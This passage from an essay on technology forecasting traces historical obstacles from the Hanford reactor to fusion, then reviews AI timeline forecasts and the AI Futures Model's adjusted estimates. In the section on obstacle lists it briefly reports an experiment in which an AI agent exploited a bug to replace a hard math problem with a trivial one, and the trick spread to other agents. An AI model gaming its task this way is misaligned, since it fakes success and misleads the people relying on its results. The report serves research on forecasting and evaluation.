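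The models were more accurate than the experts, even though the experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030, but all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from one of the institutions involved, puts the number at five out of six and warns against generalising from so few. Governments had meanwhile adopted policies that expanded the market for clean energy, which probably made costs fall faster than the earlier data implied. Forecasters have been slow to adjust, and *Clean technology cost projections*, published in 2025, describes many projections as still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

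More information doesn't necessarily make forecasts less overconfident. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested statistical predictions of when the best available technology would advance, for each year from 2005 to 2023. One model used four indicators of past advances. Adding twenty indicators about the products on the market made the predictions less accurate in most years. When the larger model gave higher probabilities, advances happened less often than it predicted.

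None of these studies recorded why a forecast failed. For that, one has to look at individual cases.

### Xenon in the Hanford reactor

During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont built the B Reactor at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium for the atomic bomb. Physicists had calculated that it needed about 1,500 tubes of uranium fuel to run. The best-known danger was that something inside the reactor would absorb too many of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going.

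The physicist John Wheeler had foreseen that splitting uranium atoms might produce a fragment that absorbed neutrons strongly enough to stop the reactor. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock, a DuPont chemist, recalls that Wheeler had calculated that trouble would start at about 150,000 barns, the unit for how readily an atom absorbs neutrons. The strongest absorber then known was at about 50,000. Wheeler and Babcock looked for the effect at an experimental reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but its instruments were too poorly calibrated to show anything, and they turned to other problems.

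The B Reactor started up on 26 September 1944 and reached its planned power, but its output then faded, and by the next evening it had stopped. Wheeler and his colleagues soon traced the cause to xenon-135, which has a neutron-absorption cross-section of about 3.5 million barns, more than 20 times Wheeler's limit.

The reactor recovered because it had room for 2,004 tubes. National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room* gives most of the credit to the DuPont engineer George Graves, while Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, gives it to Hood Worthington, who followed usual chemical engineering practice in requiring a one-third margin. Some scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The engineers loaded more fuel, and the reactor was running smoothly by November. Operators discharged the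 first batch of irradiated uranium on Christmas Day.

Babcock says he argued for the extra tubes because small design changes kept using up the spare neutrons and the reactor needed a reserve for whatever came next, not because of xenon. Adding them delayed a shipment of parts by about a week. Without them, Bankoff thinks the reactor might never have worked, while Babcock thinks it would still have made plutonium, but more slowly, running at roughly 100 megawatts instead of 250.

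### The plutonium gun

The plutonium itself was the next problem. The simplest way to set off an atomic bomb is to fire one piece of nuclear material into another, as in a gun, so that together they are large enough for an explosive chain reaction. Scientists at Los Alamos were designing a plutonium bomb of this type, called Thin Man.

According to Atomic Archive, the chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that plutonium left in a reactor for long would pick up extra neutrons and turn partly into plutonium-240. Plutonium-240 atoms often split on their own. The neutrons they release would start the chain reaction while the two pieces of plutonium in a gun-type bomb were still approaching each other, and the bomb would melt instead of exploding. Measurements on the first plutonium from a reactor confirmed the problem, and on 17 July 1944 the project's leaders gave up the gun design for plutonium.

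When Los Alamos abandoned the plutonium gun, another group had already been working on implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with explosives from all sides. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, bomb designers had built an implosion prototype by March 1944. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, reorganised the laboratory around implosion. If it had failed, the project could still have used uranium in a gun, though Atomic Archive notes that this was less efficient. The first plutonium bomb exploded in a test on 16 July 1945, one day short of a year after the laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun.

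### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it performs each second. In desktop computers it rose from about 33 million in 1990 to 3 billion (3 GHz) in 2002. The semiconductor industry's 2001 roadmap, a joint forecast that companies used to coordinate their plans, projected more than 11 GHz by 2010 and nearly 29 GHz by 2016. In 2010 most processors still ran below 4 GHz, and today the fastest desktop chips reach about 6 GHz, and only in short bursts.

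Engineers had been able to raise clock speeds because of a regularity that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974. If engineers made transistors smaller and lowered the voltage in proportion, a chip of the same size ran faster without using more power. By about 2005 they could not lower the voltage much further, because transistors designed for a very low voltage leak current even when switched off. After that, raising the clock speed made chips too hot.

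Dennard's paper had already noted that the behaviour behind the leakage would not improve as transistors shrank, and in 2001 Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned that chips would soon give off as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor if nothing changed. Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on one chip, each running at a moderate speed. The number of transistors per chip kept rising, and graphics processors, which perform thousands of calculations at once, later became the main hardware for training AI. Programmers had to split their programs into pieces that could run at the same time, and not every program splits well.

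### An HIV vaccine

In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had identified the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. She hoped a vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years, and she expected a blood test within about six months. The first blood test was licensed in March 1985, eleven months after her announcement.

She had forecast a trial, and she was not far off. The National Institutes of Health began the first American trial of a candidate HIV vaccine in 1987. People mostly remember the forecast as the promise of a vaccine, and no country had licensed one by the end of 2025. In a large trial in Thailand, reported in 2009, one combination of vaccines cut infections by about 31%. Researchers stopped a follow-up trial in South Africa in 2020 because the vaccine made no difference.

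Vaccine designers usually try to imitate the immune response that lets people recover from a disease, but hardly anyone recovers from HIV without treatment. The virus also mutates so quickly that one patient carries many variants, and a coat of sugars hides it from antibodies. Scientists already knew in 1984 that influenza mutates fast enough to escape vaccines and that viruses of HIV's type insert their genes into human cells, but it took them years to learn how severe both problems were with HIV.

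Meanwhile, drugs began to provide some of the protection expected from a vaccine. Since 2012 Americans at high risk have been able to take a pill that prevents infection, and in a trial reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women and girls who received twice-yearly injections of the drug lenacapavir caught HIV. These drugs protect people only while they keep taking them, so they are not a full substitute for a vaccine.

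### Controlled fusion

Fusion, the process that powers the sun, releases energy by joining light atoms. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, opening a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to control the release of this energy. Physicists knew they would have to heat a gas to many millions of degrees and keep it away from the walls of its container, and magnetic fields seemed able to confine it.

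The hot gas, known as a plasma, was much harder to hold than physicists had hoped. It twisted and bulged out of its magnetic field, and even in calmer conditions heat leaked out far faster than the simple theory predicted. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their machine ZETA had probably achieved fusion, but they withdrew the claim a few months later after finding that instabilities in the plasma had produced the evidence. Funding was another obstacle. A plan that the American government commissioned in 1976 estimated when a fusion reactor would be ready at several levels of funding. It projected that the lowest level would never lead to a reactor, and the government soon spent less than that.

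Whether Bhabha was right depends on what he meant. The Joint European Torus, a machine in England, released more than a megawatt of fusion power in 1991, 16 years after his deadline. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers instead of magnets, got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, and its fusion yield reached 8.6 megajoules in 2025. The lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. As of 2024, ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, planned to begin its main fusion experiments in 2039, and several private companies have announced much earlier dates. No fusion plant yet supplies electricity to a grid.

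### Methods, purposes and dates

The plutonium gun calls for a category besides blocking and delaying obstacles: the *bypassed* obstacle, which permanently stops one method while people reach the same goal by another. Which category an obstacle belongs in depends on how the forecaster worded the forecast:

| Case | Forecast of a particular method | Forecast of the purpose it served | Forecast with a date |
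|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon | Reactor of this design: delayed | Plutonium from a reactor: delayed | Late by one or two months |
| Plutonium-240 | Plutonium gun: blocked | Plutonium bomb: bypassed | Ready before the war ended |
| Chip heating | 11 GHz processor: blocked | Faster computers: bypassed | 11 GHz by 2010: blocked |
| HIV's defences | Vaccine: blocked so far | Prevention of infection: partly bypassed | Trial by 1986: late by about a year |
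| Plasma losses | Fusion with magnetic fields: delayed | Controlled fusion energy: delayed | Success by 1975: blocked |

Anyone who forecasts that a particular technique will lead to superintelligence therefore needs a larger reserve for unforeseen obstacles than someone who forecasts superintelligence by any means. Chalmers named no method for reaching AI, but his second premise depends on the method being extendible, so an obstacle to one method could make that premise false until somebody found another method. A forecaster who also names a year needs an even larger reserve, because getting around an obstacle takes time. The implosion bomb took a year even with the resources of the Manhattan Project.

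Getting around an obstacle also requires an alternative, and where people found one quickly, they had usually started on it before the obstacle appeared. Los Alamos already had an implosion prototype, Hanford already had the spare tubes, and computer scientists had been experimenting with parallel processors for decades. HIV researchers tried many vaccine designs, but most met the same difficulty, the virus's ability to evade the immune system, so the number of designs was less reassuring than it looked. A forecaster who wants to know whether an unlisted obstacle would block an intelligence explosion could ask how many different ways there are to improve AI and whether a single obstacle could stop them all.

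### Unforeseen or underrated

Somebody had identified most of these obstacles in advance, though people often cite them as unforeseen. Wheeler had raised the problem of neutron-absorbing fragments, Seaborg had raised the problem of plutonium-240, and chip designers had described the leakage. Physicists had published work on one kind of plasma instability in 1954, the year before Bhabha's speech, though they later discovered many more. HIV's ability to evade the immune system comes closest to a real surprise. In each case the experts mainly misjudged the size of the problem.

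If that pattern is general, forecasters should raise the probabilities of the obstacles on their lists and keep a smaller reserve for unlisted ones. The pattern is nearly the opposite of the one in the fault-tree experiments, where people gave too much weight to the listed causes. But those participants had to divide a fixed hundred failures among the causes, which kept them from underrating every cause at once, as the scientists at Hanford were able to do.

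Hindsight makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Historians who know how a project went wrong can search the records for someone who warned about it, and in a large project somebody has usually worried about almost everything. A National Academies report on disruptive technologies similarly notes that useful data existed before surprise attacks such as Pearl Harbor, but analysts missed its importance for various reasons. An obstacle that one scientist mentioned once may be no better represented in a forecast than one nobody thought of.

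None of the scored studies separates obstacles that forecasters didn't foresee from those they listed but underrated. The studies classify forecasts by subject, method and length, and record whether and when the event occurred. Benjamin and colleagues also merged the two kinds of obstacle in their safety margins. A researcher could separate them by finding old forecasts that stated their assumptions and failed, then checking whether the cause of each failure was among those assumptions. Kott and Perconti's sources would be a reasonable place to start, since several of them contained caveats that the study removed.

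### Which cases people remember

These five cases can't show how common blocking obstacles are, because they are all famous. Writers retell the forecast of an HIV vaccine far more often than the forecast of an HIV blood test, which was made in the same announcement and came true five months late. A Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass from such a list would mostly reflect what historians find interesting. Muehlhauser found the same problem in arguments about whether long-range forecasting works, where writers on each side list a few successful or failed predictions that support their view.

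Forecasts can just as easily leave out unexpected successes. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and the B Reactor started eleven years later. Less dramatically, the cost of solar panels has fallen faster than many forecasters expected. *Suspense and surprise in the book of technology* (2024) uses American patents to study surprising innovations separately from "suspense", its term for combinations of existing technologies that people expected but have not yet realised, such as the flying car.

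A forecaster might hope that unforeseen obstacles and unforeseen help cancel out. Whether they do depends on how confident the forecast already is. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an unlisted obstacle that would prevent an intelligence explosion, and an independent 20% chance of an unlisted breakthrough that would bring one about whatever the obstacles. Someone who gave an explosion 50% before considering surprises should now give it

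0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.52

which is almost no change. Someone who started at 90% should go down to about 78%, because a breakthrough helps only where the explosion would otherwise have failed, and a confident forecaster has left few such cases for it to rescue.

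## The record of AI forecasts, in both directions

Forecasts about computing came true more often than forecasts about other technologies, but for decades AI was an exception. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and that the pioneers of each method tended to begin with optimistic predictions and end in disappointment. Many of those predictions had looked reasonable, so he thought their failure should make people revise their expectations significantly. Since about 2020, forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it.

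### Dates that passed

Chalmers lists four dated predictions. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a singularity by 2021. Both were wrong. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030, so those two could still come true.

Yudkowsky got his date by extrapolating growth in computing speed, and by 2010 he had stopped endorsing it. Chalmers thought hardware trends were a poor guide because the main difficulty was finding the right algorithms, which nobody had come close to doing. He took the field's record into account in his own forecast and would have been surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but he gave it better than even odds by 2100.

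Good's missed forecast is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks. He wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" before the end of the century, which left a lot of room for being wrong about the date. He expressed no doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow, but nobody has yet been able to test that claim because no such machine has been built.

### Common sense as an obstacle

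In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, suggested that machine translation might be a reality in important fields within three to five years.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and one of the first full-time researchers on machine translation, argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible. His example was a story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it "in the pen". Readers know that the pen is a playpen because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A machine would need an encyclopaedia of such facts, and Bar-Hillel called the idea of giving it one "utterly chimerical".

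The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, generalised the point in a 2012 essay on the *first step fallacy*, as he called it, following Bar-Hillel. People who commit it treat an early success as the first step on a continuous path to their goal, and may overlook a serious problem further on. Dreyfus compared them to somebody who climbs a hill and concludes that they will reach the sky if they keep going. The AI researchers of the 1960s overlooked the problem of common-sense knowledge. Their programs could solve puzzles in small artificial worlds, but nobody could write down all the facts that people take for granted, or a way for a program to find the few that mattered in a given situation.

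The obstacle Dreyfus described was unanticipated, although some people had seen part of it, as with the wartime reactor and the plutonium gun. Warren Weaver and John McCarthy had both identified the problem but badly underestimated how hard it was. Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum did much to start research on machine translation, had discussed words with several meanings and proposed that the machine look at more of the surrounding words. McCarthy, who gave AI its name, published a paper on programs with common sense in 1959.

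Computers did eventually overcome the obstacle. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense made up of sentences much like Bar-Hillel's. In one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the machine has to work out what "it" refers to. By 2019, language models were answering more than 90% of the questions correctly, though researchers disagreed about whether that amounted to common sense. Current models easily interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence about the toy box. The obstacle therefore lasted about sixty years, against a forecast of three to five. Chess also took longer than forecast. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and it took forty.

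Nobody solved the common-sense problem as Bar-Hillel had stated it. The Cyc project began entering everyday facts by hand in 1984, but the models that succeeded picked up such facts while learning to predict text. The problem therefore stopped the method of hand-written rules, and researchers bypassed it by using a different method.

Dreyfus was right about the programs he criticised, but in 2012 he wrote that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI. That year, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the current wave of AI research. Neither early success nor a long delay is enough to establish whether an approach will lead to further progress.

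### Human-level AI in about twenty years

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the oldest from 1950. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after making their predictions. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

If those forecasters had been measuring progress towards a real date, their estimates of the remaining time should have shortened over the decades. The estimates stayed near twenty years, which suggests that the forecasters were mostly guessing. The analysis covers nothing after 2012, and some of the predictions in it still haven't come due. It also included only people who had chosen to publish a date. AI Impacts later re-examined the same collection and found that the groups did differ, with researchers working specifically on general AI expecting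 it sooner than other AI researchers.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022, the 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament predicted, among other things, how well AI would do on several tests. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

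| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models would improve. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have put the chance of all four at about 3 in 100,000. Like the seven engineers who misjudged the same embankment, the forecasters probably made one mistake that affected several of their forecasts.

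The same participants who were too cautious about AI were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The domain experts' median was 0.60 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. A correction that moved every forecast later would have improved the carbon capture forecasts and made the AI ones worse.

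The superforecasters may have relied too heavily on the ordinary pace of change, which is usually a good guide. On the 38 questions that had resolved by the time of the analysis, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

Better information helped some forecasters more than others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

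AI researchers' forecasts about their own field were also too slow. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that people who had published AI papers estimated in a 2022 survey that AI would write simple Python code in around 2027. In the 2023 survey, the estimate was 2025, although AI could arguably do it already. Between the two surveys, the median estimate for when AI could do every task better or more cheaply than people moved 13 years earlier.

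Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, asks when general AI will arrive. The median answer was 50 years away in 2020, then 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. (Yudkowsky co-wrote the book, and the page gives no date of its own.) The answer to a second Metaculus question, about a weaker kind of general AI, also became about 25 years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

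Repeated revisions in the same direction are a bad sign, because good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If anything, the date should have drifted later, since each year without general AI rules out the earliest possibilities. Metaculus users had apparently been underrating the evidence for rapid progress for several years. The question is also flawed because it requires robotics abilities but not the ability to work independently for long periods, so changes in the date don't only reflect changed views about AI research.

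The trend has since reversed at least once. By February 2026 the Metaculus median was 2033 again, two years later than a year before. The forecasting company FutureSearch noted that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford had also moved their dates later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed a survey whose median predictions for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate, though respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

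Someone who had studied the first sixty years of AI forecasting and assigned a high probability to unforeseen obstacles would have made poor forecasts in the early 2020s. But nearly all these forecasts are about how soon AI will do something, not about what will happen afterwards. 80,000 Hours reports that the AI researchers surveyed gave an intelligence explosion about a 50% chance once AI can do every task, but there are no past outcomes to check that estimate against.

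### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. The scenario describes in enough detail for people to check how AI would speed up AI research.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the speed of each numerical trend with its speed in AI 2027, a scenario they had co-written. In February they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a change expected to take a year would take about a year and a half. AI 2027 had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion.

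Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated the overall figure by grouping the predictions into categories before averaging. When they averaged the individual predictions instead, they got 75%, although they consider that a worse indicator.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The update no longer graded some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which may explain part of the increase. Some of the worst misses were not technical. The update names public awareness of AI as the biggest error, though Lifland and his colleagues wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure of it. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by the middle of 2026, and there was no sign of that.

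The scenario's writers assigned these grades themselves. Still, the grades generally show many trends running somewhat late, which looks more like ordinary optimism about dates than like one unforeseen obstacle. Their method also can't detect an obstacle that would matter only at a later stage, which was Dreyfus's complaint about treating first steps as evidence of later success.

In August, the quantity furthest behind the AI 2027 schedule was the speed-up that AI gives to software research at AI companies, and the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how large it was at the start of the scenario. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to calculate that AI was making AI progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If METR is right, that is five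 months ahead of AI 2027. Even their most aggressive model, less than three months old, had put the probability of so large a speed-up by November below 4%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also relied on METR's report, so the two analyses are not independent.

The swing from furthest behind to five months ahead in one quarter partly reflects a real change in AI and partly shows how hard the speed-up is to measure. It is also the first scored evidence about the feedback itself. The superforecasters of 2022 and the AI Futures Project had very different views of AI, yet each gave a probability of only a few per cent to a fast outcome that then occurred.

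Kokotajlo's forecast for coding automation has also moved in both directions. The milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. He pushed his dates later during 2025. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that his median had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, it was November 2027.

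### Four lists of obstacles

Four lists of obstacles, spread over sixteen years, give a rough check on how the list has grown, though the history of forecasts doesn't settle how complete today's list is. Each row of the table below is an obstacle that at least one of the four includes as a separate item.

Chalmers's 2010 list has eight obstacles in his three classes. Luke Muehlhauser, who later reviewed technology forecasts for Open Philanthropy, and Anna Salamon listed four "speed bumps" in 2012. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives four obstacles to an intelligence explosion and argues that such a surprising claim needs very strong evidence. The newest list, in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, has seven. They use AGI to mean human-level AI and ASI to mean superintelligence.

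| Obstacle | 2010 | 2012 | 2024 | 2026 | Earlier obstacle that might cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence is near the limit | New | | | | |
| People can't build anything more intelligent than themselves | New | | | | |
| Each generation improves less than the last | New | | | | |
| The ability that improves itself brings few others with it | New | | | | |
| Disaster | New | Yes | | | |
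| Shortage of energy, money or other resources | New | | Yes | Yes | |
| Unwillingness to continue | New | Yes | | | |
| Deliberate prevention | New | | | Yes | |
| End of Moore's law, the steady growth in transistors per chip | | New | | | Shortage of resources |
| The easy discoveries run out | | New | Yes | Yes | Smaller improvements |
| One slow step holds back the rest | | | New | | |
| Intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power | | | New | | Smaller improvements |
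| Suitable training data runs out | | | | New | Shortage of resources |
| Today's kind of neural network isn't enough | | | | New | People can't build it |
| AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | | | | New | People can't build it |
| Nobody can test superhuman ability fast enough | | | | New | One slow step |

If each row counts as a separate obstacle, the three later lists added two, two and four obstacles, so eight of their 15 entries were new. If the later obstacles instead fall under those in the last column, the three lists added none, one and none, and the 2010 list was almost complete.

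The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next entry somebody writes will be a new obstacle, by dividing the number of obstacles that appear exactly once by the total number of entries. The four lists have 23 entries between them. Taking the rows separately, 11 obstacles appear exactly once, so the estimate is 11/23, or 48%. After merging, only two appear exactly once, and the estimate falls to 2/23, or 9%. The estimate therefore depends on how broadly one describes an obstacle.

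The broad descriptions have the same weakness as Chalmers's classes. Someone who listed "shortage of resources" in 2010 would in a sense have covered a shortage of training data, but could not have estimated how likely that particular shortage was.

Each percentage estimates the chance that the next item on a list will be new. It is not the probability that an unforeseen obstacle will stop an intelligence explosion, because a new item may be very unlikely to do that. Genewein and colleagues pair each of their obstacles with things that might overcome it, and they leave open whether any of the obstacles would do more than slow progress. One obstacle, for example, is that easy discoveries run out, and they cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They reply that a company could run 20 times as many copies of an AI researcher within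 hours or weeks, though the copies would still have to wait for their experiments.

The lists also aren't independent samples. Muehlhauser and Salamon drew on Chalmers, Thorstad wrote partly in reply to him, and the DeepMind team credits him with the idea of a deliberate slowdown. These links make repetition more likely and make the list look more complete than it is. The lists also differ in subject, since the 2012 list covers obstacles on the way to human-level AI and the 2026 list starts from that point. Choosing different lists or merging different rows would change the figures.

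The newest entries suggest that further ones might come from new methods and abilities in AI. In 2010 hardly anybody could have worried that AI companies would run short of text, because nobody was training systems on a large share of all the text there is. The problem of testing superhuman ability has become more visible because AI systems have started to defeat the tests. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents worked on mathematical problems at a simulated conference. One found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly to others, though some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. The DeepMind team calls its list non-exhaustive and thinks major changes in how people build AI are almost impossible to predict. All four lists omit any obstacles peculiar to those future methods.

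Muehlhauser and Salamon also listed massive datasets among the things that might speed up AI research. They were right, since language models got past Bar-Hillel's obstacle by training on enormous amounts of text. Fourteen years after their list, the DeepMind team includes the supply of that text among the things that might run out.

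## Reserves for the unknown in current forecasts of an intelligence explosion

A few forecasters now publish two estimates, one from a computer model and one adjusted by hand to allow for whatever the model leaves out. The AI Futures Project has done this several times since December 2025, so its posts provide a rare dated record of how large a reserve particular people thought they needed and how it changed as evidence came in.

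### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model simulates AI research at the leading company. Its main quantity is *effective compute*, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A company can raise effective compute by buying more chips or finding better algorithms.

The simulation begins with AI gradually taking over coding, until it reaches the *automated coder* milestone, when the company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. The December 2025 version estimated the effective compute needed to reach this milestone by extrapolating METR's measurements of the longest coding tasks AI systems can complete, judged by how long they take a person. AI speeds up research even before then, so effective compute grows faster and the milestone arrives sooner.

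Good programmers also need *research taste*, the model's term for skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Once AI systems have enough of it, the simulation reaches the *superhuman AI researcher*, a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

In the next stage, takeoff, AI systems with better research taste find improvements faster, but each improvement uses up an idea and the remaining ones are harder to find. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger, which the forecasters measure by comparing how long each successive doubling of the speed-up from AI takes. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, ten doublings take a little over three years, and even an endless series would finish in three years and four months. If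 each takes 20% longer than the one before, ten doublings take 26 years.

With the December parameters, the middle estimate was the slow case, in which each doubling took 20% longer. Doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shrank at least as fast as in the 70% example. These figures include only improvements in research taste. The full simulation also adds chips over time, which makes its takeoffs faster.

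The program runs the simulation many times with different parameter values and reports how often each date comes up. Some of the parameters come from measurements, and the forecasters describe the rest as intuitive guesses. The resulting range of dates accounts for uncertainty about the parameters but not for processes that the equations omit, so the forecasters have to allow for those by hand.

### Changing the output by hand

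In December 2025, with Eli Lifland's parameter values, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown limitations and mistakes in the model. He also thought a shortage of suitable training data might slow progress more than in the model. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his own median from 2029 to 2030, partly to err on the side of caution.

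| Forecaster | Quantity | Model's output | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Median date of the automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Date by which an automated coder is 90% likely | 2062 | 2085 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Median date of the automated coder | 2029 | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Median date of the automated coder | December 2027 | November 2027 |
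| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Superintelligence within one year of the automated coder | 26% | 30% |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Superintelligence within three years of the automated coder | 43% | 60% |

The last two rows matter most for an intelligence explosion, and they go in the opposite direction from the others. Lifland thought that unknown mistakes would, on average, make takeoff slower than the model predicted, but he raised the probability of a fast takeoff because he gave more weight to omissions he could name. For example, the model leaves out AI that designs and builds chips, and a shift towards research that needs fewer experiments. His published figures combine the two kinds of adjustment, so readers can't tell how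 much he lowered the probability to account for unknown mistakes.

Lifland had allowed for model error before. The model for AI 2027, published in April 2025, gave a median of December 2028 for a slightly more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder. He put his own median at 2030, partly in case the model was wrong or incomplete. The team later found that the model had effectively assumed that software research never gets harder, had left out the computing power that experiments need, and had a bug in how it estimated the help that AI was giving to researchers. The replacement model put the superhuman coder three to five years later, and most of that change came from fixing the model instead of from new evidence about AI. By this measure, Lifland had been right about the direction of the error but had allowed for less than half of it, much as the mechanics had moved only 41% of the missing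 probability to "other".

By August 2026 the reserves were shrinking. Lifland still moved his dates later for unknown mistakes, but by less than before, because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly. The team had also added two ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. To their surprise, both gave dates close to those from METR's task lengths. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason for more confidence. He had added a year in December, but now he accepted the model's distribution, narrowed it slightly and moved the median one month earlier.

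Halstead, publishing his first forecast with the group, was more cautious. He thought the model's probabilities were too confident and cut each by about ten points. If we treat these cuts as a simple reserve for obstacles outside the model, going from 70% to 60% sets aside 14% of the model's probability, and going from nearly 90% to 80% sets aside about 11%. The reserve should be smaller for the later date, since researchers have five more years to get past a delaying obstacle, but it hardly falls. Halstead therefore seems to have been reserving mostly for obstacles that would last.

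For takeoff, he wrote that real AI research has many more steps and interacting stages than the model, and that some unknown ones might have to happen in sequence, however many AI researchers were available. He therefore gave each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of having a minimum length of six months. This stretches a quarter of the takeoffs shorter than six months to that length. It does not change the probability that superintelligence follows the automated coder within a year, because a three-month takeoff stretched to six months still finishes in that time. The adjustment treats unlisted obstacles as short delays of a known size, and a longer delay would have needed a separate allowance.

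His adjustment for a named omission, AI that speeds up chip production, was much larger. He capped each takeoff at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, with equal probability for each of the four options. This reduces the probability of a takeoff longer than two years by a quarter, longer than five years by half and longer than ten years by three quarters.

Until the summer of 2026, the team's model applied each software improvement immediately. But a better algorithm helps only after someone has trained a new AI system that uses it, which takes time. When the team added these training runs to the model, very fast takeoffs became less likely. AI researchers already knew that training takes time, so the omission was more like the starter failure left out of the fault tree than an undiscovered law of nature. The August post acknowledged in a footnote that "there might be similar things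 we haven't thought of yet."

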